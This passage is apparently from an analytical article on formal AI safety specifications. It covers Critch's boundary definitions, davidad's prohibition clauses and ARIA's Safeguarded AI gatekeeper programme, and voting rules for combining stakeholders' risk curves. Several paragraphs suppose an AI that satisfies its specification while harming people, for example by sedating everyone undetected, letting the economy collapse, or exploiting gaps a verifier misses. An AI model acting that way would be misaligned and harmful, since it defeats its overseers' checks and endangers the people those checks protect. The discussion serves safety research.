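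The split between active and passive features is also uncertain. Garrabrant doubted that every feature of a boundary is naturally either active or passive, since the inside and the environment may both control the same feature. Critch suggested assigning each feature by its Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. This always gives an answer, but Garrabrant found it too approximate.

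Critch's formula also assumes a single clock that ticks for the whole world. davidad called this "clearly inadequate" and preferred to order events by which could have caused which, while Garrabrant wanted to remove time from the definition. If the single clock is kept, the length of a tick affects the result. If one tick lasts a second, a flash of light can enter the eye and change a person's thoughts within the same tick. The eye's state at the start of the tick did not include the flash, so the formula counts ordinary sight as infiltration.

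A more serious defect is that infiltration measures correlation under an assumed distribution of histories, which requires variation. Suppose the environment's bit in the one-bit example is always 1. It still sets the inner state directly half the time, but a constant bit carries no information, so infiltration falls to 0. An AI that sedated everyone in every history in the distribution could score 0 in the same way. To detect this, the verifier has to intervene in the model by setting the bit to 0 and checking whether the inner state changes. davidad's later test does make such a comparison, because it depends on what the action causes. In that respect it resembles the causal definition of harm, with prediction error in place of utility.

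### Borderline cases

A commenter on the dialogue with Lakin asked how much of a toxin one person may expose another to. Breathing out carbon dioxide near someone seems acceptable, and so perhaps does serving them a little alcohol, but not a lot. The commenter could not think of a universal threshold and suggested that some boundaries follow local law and custom. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) offers a partial ordering. Injecting someone with harmless saline violates a boundary, injecting a deadly poison dissolves it, and preventing dissolution matters more. The ordering is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which substances kill and at what dose, which is the kind of biology that made DNA synthesis hard to specify.

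Viruses are another difficult case, raised in the discussion of Lakin's post on membranes. They generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in much as it takes in nutrients. It is hard to explain why only the virus violates the cell's boundary without referring to what is good for the cell. davidad's test could distinguish the two, because an infected cell departs from the model of a normal one, but it relies on a description of normal functioning.

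### Are the prohibitions enough?

Several of davidad's verdicts concern actions that would kill people without piercing a boundary, so he wanted separate clauses for clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. According to an account of his plan quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the boundary clauses would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the blanket. Davidad was trying to prevent catastrophe, so treating cancer could wait but preventing famine could not. On their own, the boundary clauses are not a conservative specification, because an AI could satisfy them and let everyone starve.

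A commenter on the same compilation argued that no finite list of duties would ensure existential safety. In the commenter's example, AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, yet the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin answered that an AI that had agreed to support people would be stealing from them by breaking the agreement, but this applies only if there was an agreement. Davidad's original post gives a better answer. Its Q includes a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for at least each person's previous standard of living, so an AI bound by that clause could not simply stop maintaining the economy.

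The extra clause makes the specification more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be feasible. An AI can obey a prohibition on its own conduct by doing nothing, but to fulfill a duty to supply food it must act competently for as long as the duty lasts, perhaps through droughts and wars.

Another commenter, writing under Lakin's post on membranes, thought that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone would always find a gap. For example, it could create and torment other minds that the person cares about, without touching the person. A specification could protect those minds too, if its writers decided that they count, but the commenter expected a superhuman AI to find gaps that no human could anticipate. This objection applies to any specification that leaves something out. It is strongest when the AI already wants to do harm, and weaker when the AI is merely indifferent and the specification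 blocks the most likely ways it could do damage.

Davidad presented his plan as a stopgap for perhaps decades, and did not claim that prohibitions would secure a good future. He wrote that something closer to learning human values would be necessary in the long run.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

davidad's programme has since moved towards software. It belongs to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and broaden its tools for mathematical proof. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Critch's series lists a firewall among its examples of boundaries, and this is a much easier one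 to protect than a person. Engineers design its channels and can write down exactly what may pass. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (2026) adds that timely international agreement on checking AI outputs through a gatekeeper has become less likely, and davidad has moved to an advisory role.

Theorists were still citing Critch's construction in Part 3a in June 2026. The political side of the idea reappeared in Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), which proposed a superhuman AI with the narrow task of keeping the peace. Neyman learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and davidad had considered nearly the same thing in 2022. The watchman would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave individual murders to the police. A commenter pointed out that it would struggle to distinguish legitimate influence from propaganda, the same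 difficulty davidad had met with adverts. Neyman expects the major powers to negotiate the watchman's duties, with something like a court to settle unclear cases, and does not seek a mathematical definition of them.

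## Setting acceptable limits with many stakeholders

Even after engineers agree on the form of a specification, someone has to choose the numbers in it. The battery controller passed its check because its risk of overheating was below 0.001, but the physics of batteries doesn't determine what risk is acceptable. A stricter limit would mean slower charging, and the people who want fast charging may not be the ones who live next to the battery. Whoever sets the limit decides how to trade speed against safety and whose interests count. Dalrymple and colleagues would leave this choice to collective deliberation.

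Few agreed limits exist for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a risk tolerance that society accepts, developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering while measuring themselves against speculative thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the leading AI companies judge whether a risk is acceptable by capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than how much harm it may cause. The companies also often leave out safety margins.

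### The methods ARIA asked for

In October 2024, ARIA called for proposals to work on the social side of its Safeguarded AI programme, offering £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025. It sought tools for deliberation about specifications, bargaining solutions for people with irreconcilable goals or risk tolerances, ways to combine several groups' reach-avoid specifications, and processes to elicit societal risk curves. These curves, which are common in nuclear energy and aviation, limit how often accidents of each size may happen, with size usually measured in deaths.

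ARIA funded six teams. Markus Brill's team studies how to combine people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on formal models of society. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies how to govern organisations that develop advanced AI. Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang work on verifying safety without exposing private information. Brill's team has published results on combining limits, discussed below.

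### Informing people and asking them

Most people have no considered view on how often the controller of a power grid may fail, so a deliberative process usually starts by informing them. Before representative samples of Americans and Indians discussed AI agents, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll about Colorado's AI law, in which the organisers compared the answers of 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with those of control groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that small groups like these can have well-informed discussions but are less representative and have less reach, while referendums and online consultations include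 more people but in less depth.

The organisers then have to decide what to ask participants to produce. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a process in which about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what counts as political bias in an AI system. They produced 400 prompts and 107 evaluation criteria, with more than 70% agreement across political groups. These prompts and criteria are enough to test a chatbot, but a verifier needs a formal clause that includes a number.

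Experts can supply part of what the clause needs. One team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply chains while building mathematical models of those chains. These professionals know how shipments go wrong, but patients have at least as good a claim to be heard on how much risk of missing medicine is acceptable.

Answers about risk also depend on how the organisers phrase the question. One accident in 10 million years and a chance of 1 in 100,000 over a century describe the same risk, but people may accept it in one form and reject it in the other. The organisers must also say what the limit applies to. If 1,000 sites each run a system with a limit of one accident in 10 million years, the limits together allow one accident in 10,000 years.

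Yes-or-no questions about concrete proposals are easier to answer. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) presents a procedure that asks only such questions. An algorithm proposes a way of deploying a system, which may be a mixture of several options, and asks stakeholders whether they accept it. It continues until it finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. In one example, each of three options is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but all three accept a mixture that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time. In another, two stakeholders each insist on a different option at least 60% of the time, so no mixture can satisfy both. When the algorithm proves that no acceptable mixture exists, designers know to change the options instead of searching for a compromise. In the worst case, the number of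 questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so the method is better suited to small groups than to large populations.

### Combining two risk curves

Suppose an AI system will run a chemical plant, and the plant's customers and the residents of the nearby town have to agree on a risk curve. Both groups allow one accident with at least one death per 1,000 years. For accidents with at least 100 deaths, the customers allow one per 100,000 years and the residents one per 10 million years. So the customers want an accident with 100 times as many deaths to be 100 times as rare, while the residents want it to be 10,000 times as rare, perhaps because a disaster of that size would also destroy the town.

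The verifier finds that the system would cause such accidents at a rate of 5 in 10 million per year. One way to combine the two limits is to take their geometric mean, √(10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷) = 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million.

| Limit used | Accidents with at least 100 deaths, per year | System at 5 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' limit | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 1 million | Passes |
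| Residents' limit | 1 in 10 million | Fails |

Even if all stakeholders agree on the world model, the proof and the definition of an accident, whether the system is judged acceptable still depends on the rule for combining their limits.

Bargaining theory offers one argument for the geometric mean. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of both sides' gains compared with having no agreement. If each group minds every tenfold change in the limit equally, and finds a breakdown of talks exactly as bad as accepting the other group's limit, the Nash solution is the geometric mean. But a breakdown might instead mean that the plant does without the AI system. If the residents are content with that, they have no reason to accept anything looser than their own limit, and the system fails. Someone therefore has to choose which outcome counts as the baseline, just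 as someone has to choose the default in definitions of harm.

An average also rewards exaggeration. If the residents claim to want a limit of 1 in a billion, the geometric mean falls to 1 in 10 million, the limit they actually want. The median of many individual answers is harder to manipulate, since a voter who wants a limit below the median can't lower the median by naming a more extreme one. However, if 70% of voters want the customers' limit, the median is the customers' limit and the other 30% have no influence.

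Mixing options can sometimes avoid the conflict. Choo and colleagues mention sending 90% of a system's traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. At the plant, suppose a simple backup controller causes no major accidents and the AI system's accidents are proportional to its running time. If the AI system runs for a fifth of the time, the accident rate falls to 1 in 10 million, which both groups accept, but the plant gives up four-fifths of the benefit. The method also assumes that people judge a mixture by its average, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the AI system should never run.

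Reach-avoid specifications are also hard to combine. If several groups each name places that a hospital robot must avoid, the cautious solution is to forbid all of them, but this may leave no route to the target. In its call, ARIA suggested combining the specifications into a single function that scores each possible course of events. This makes the problem solvable, but it turns each prohibition into a penalty, so the robot could cross one group's forbidden corridor if the gain elsewhere was large enough.

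### Majorities and vetoes

In the ARIA-funded paper *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy, Brill and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that respects both majorities and minorities. Each voter rates the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The rule then approves any number of options, possibly none, and leaves the final choice among them for later.

Under the "disapproval veto core", a group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. For a group with 30% of the voters, that share must exceed 70%. Smaller groups need a larger share, so they can veto only the options they like least. The rule protects cohesive minorities, but it can approve an option that hardly anyone accepts if its opponents don't agree on enough options they prefer. In survey data from nine political elections, the least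 popular option it approved typically had the support of only 4% of voters.

Dong and colleagues therefore prefer the "approval-weighted veto core", which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option. If 30 voters object and 70 accept, the objectors count as 30/70, or about 43%, and can block the option if they prefer only about 57% of the options to it. An option that fewer than half of the voters accept cannot pass.

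They tested the rules on five datasets, including judgements of AI answers to ethical questions and a survey about priorities for kidney transplants. In 50 of 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of 60 about kidney transplants, a simple majority rule approved options that a minority should have been able to block, while the approval-weighted rule never did. These results show that the problem is common in real opinions. However, none of the datasets contains a safety specification, and the analysis assumes that people vote truthfully.

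The veto also depends on the list of options. Suppose the 30 objectors prefer eight of ten proposed limits to the one they reject, so they can block it under either rule. If someone adds ten even looser limits to the list, the objectors prefer only eight of 20 and lose their veto. Whoever draws up the list could therefore remove the veto without changing anyone's vote.

### From an agreed limit to a formal clause

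Suppose the customers and the residents settle on the geometric mean. An engineer might write the agreement as two clauses:

- Accidents with at least one death happen at most once in 1,000 years.
- Accidents with at least 100 deaths happen at most once in a million years.

A system that kills 99 people once every 1,000 years satisfies both clauses. If the groups meant the limit to fall steadily between the two points, the system causes accidents of this size about 1,000 times too often. Most participants could not have found this gap by reading a temporal logic formula, but they can see from the example that something is wrong. They can then ask for more clauses, for instance at 10 and 50 deaths.

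AI could help find such examples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases where two candidates differ. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* calls for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people are left having to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, so these need the most careful auditing.

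Programmers have a similar problem when an AI agent writes code from an informal request. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (March 2026), which Ammann lists among the works behind the programme, calls this a grand challenge for reliable coding. A programmer can run the program and see whether the result is what they meant. People who set a limit on disasters must rely on simulated accidents, which come from the same world model as the proof. If the model leaves out a way for the plant to explode, no counterexample will show it. A search that finds no counterexample may also have missed one.

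Counterexamples work best when everyone agrees that they show a mistake. They are less helpful for contested cases, such as familiar kinds of advertising, where participants disagree about whether the example shows a gap in the specification or acceptable behaviour. The group then has to settle the disagreement using whatever rule it has for combining views.

### How the programme changed

Deliberation had a larger role in ARIA's original plan. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed specifications. It also planned processes for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate on which risks were acceptable and whether to go ahead with each new deployment, release or publication. It acknowledged a substantial risk in making AI obey arbitrary specifications, namely that these "may not be adequately informed by all affected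 stakeholders".

The change of course in late 2025 moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA explained that the programme had been based on the possibility that dangerous dual-use AI would not become openly available, and that progress had proved this wrong.

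The May 2026 thesis, written under the new director, Nora Ammann, still lists eliciting and combining preferences as an open challenge, including when information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete. But starting with cybersecurity postpones the hardest test, which is whether residents and customers can agree on a risk curve. People rarely disagree about whether a program should leak passwords, so verifying a library won't test this. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for that test.

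### Does a procedure solve the value specification problem?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls human disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", and adds that institutions such as voting manage disagreement in ways people accept. A vote on the risk curve would at best give the losing side a reason to accept the chosen limit, without showing that the limit is correct.

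*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) argues that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, is well suited to handling conflicting human input. Researchers can use it to work out what each rule implies, which makes the problem more tractable because nobody has to write down everyone's values. But choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) says that people should also decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Someone would then have to choose the council. In practice, a legislature or regulator would probably make the final choice, and the specification would be about as legitimate as that body.

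None of these rules gives a veto to people without a vote, whether they live across a border or have not been born yet. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that finding and empowering marginalised people takes institutional work that a formal framework can help evaluate but not replace.

A risk curve can hide unfairness even when everyone votes, because it shows how many people die but not who they are. If one person dies every 1,000 years and the victim is always one of ten maintenance workers, each worker's annual risk is 1 in 10,000. If the same risk were spread evenly over a million residents, each resident's annual risk would be 1 in a billion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk, which often conflict. A specification can limit both, but only if its writers consult the workers.

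Another problem is that participants approve a limit in ordinary language, while the verifier enforces a formula they can't read. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, as Ammann did, that outsiders can dispute an explicit specification. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions behind a risk assessment, and regulators and the public can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that proof certificates let parties who distrust each other check compliance, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible.

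The reply is weaker when the formula leaves the definition of injury to a neural network. Challenging a formula also takes money and skill. The plant's owner can hire a logician to look for gaps, but the residents may need a regulator to do it for them.
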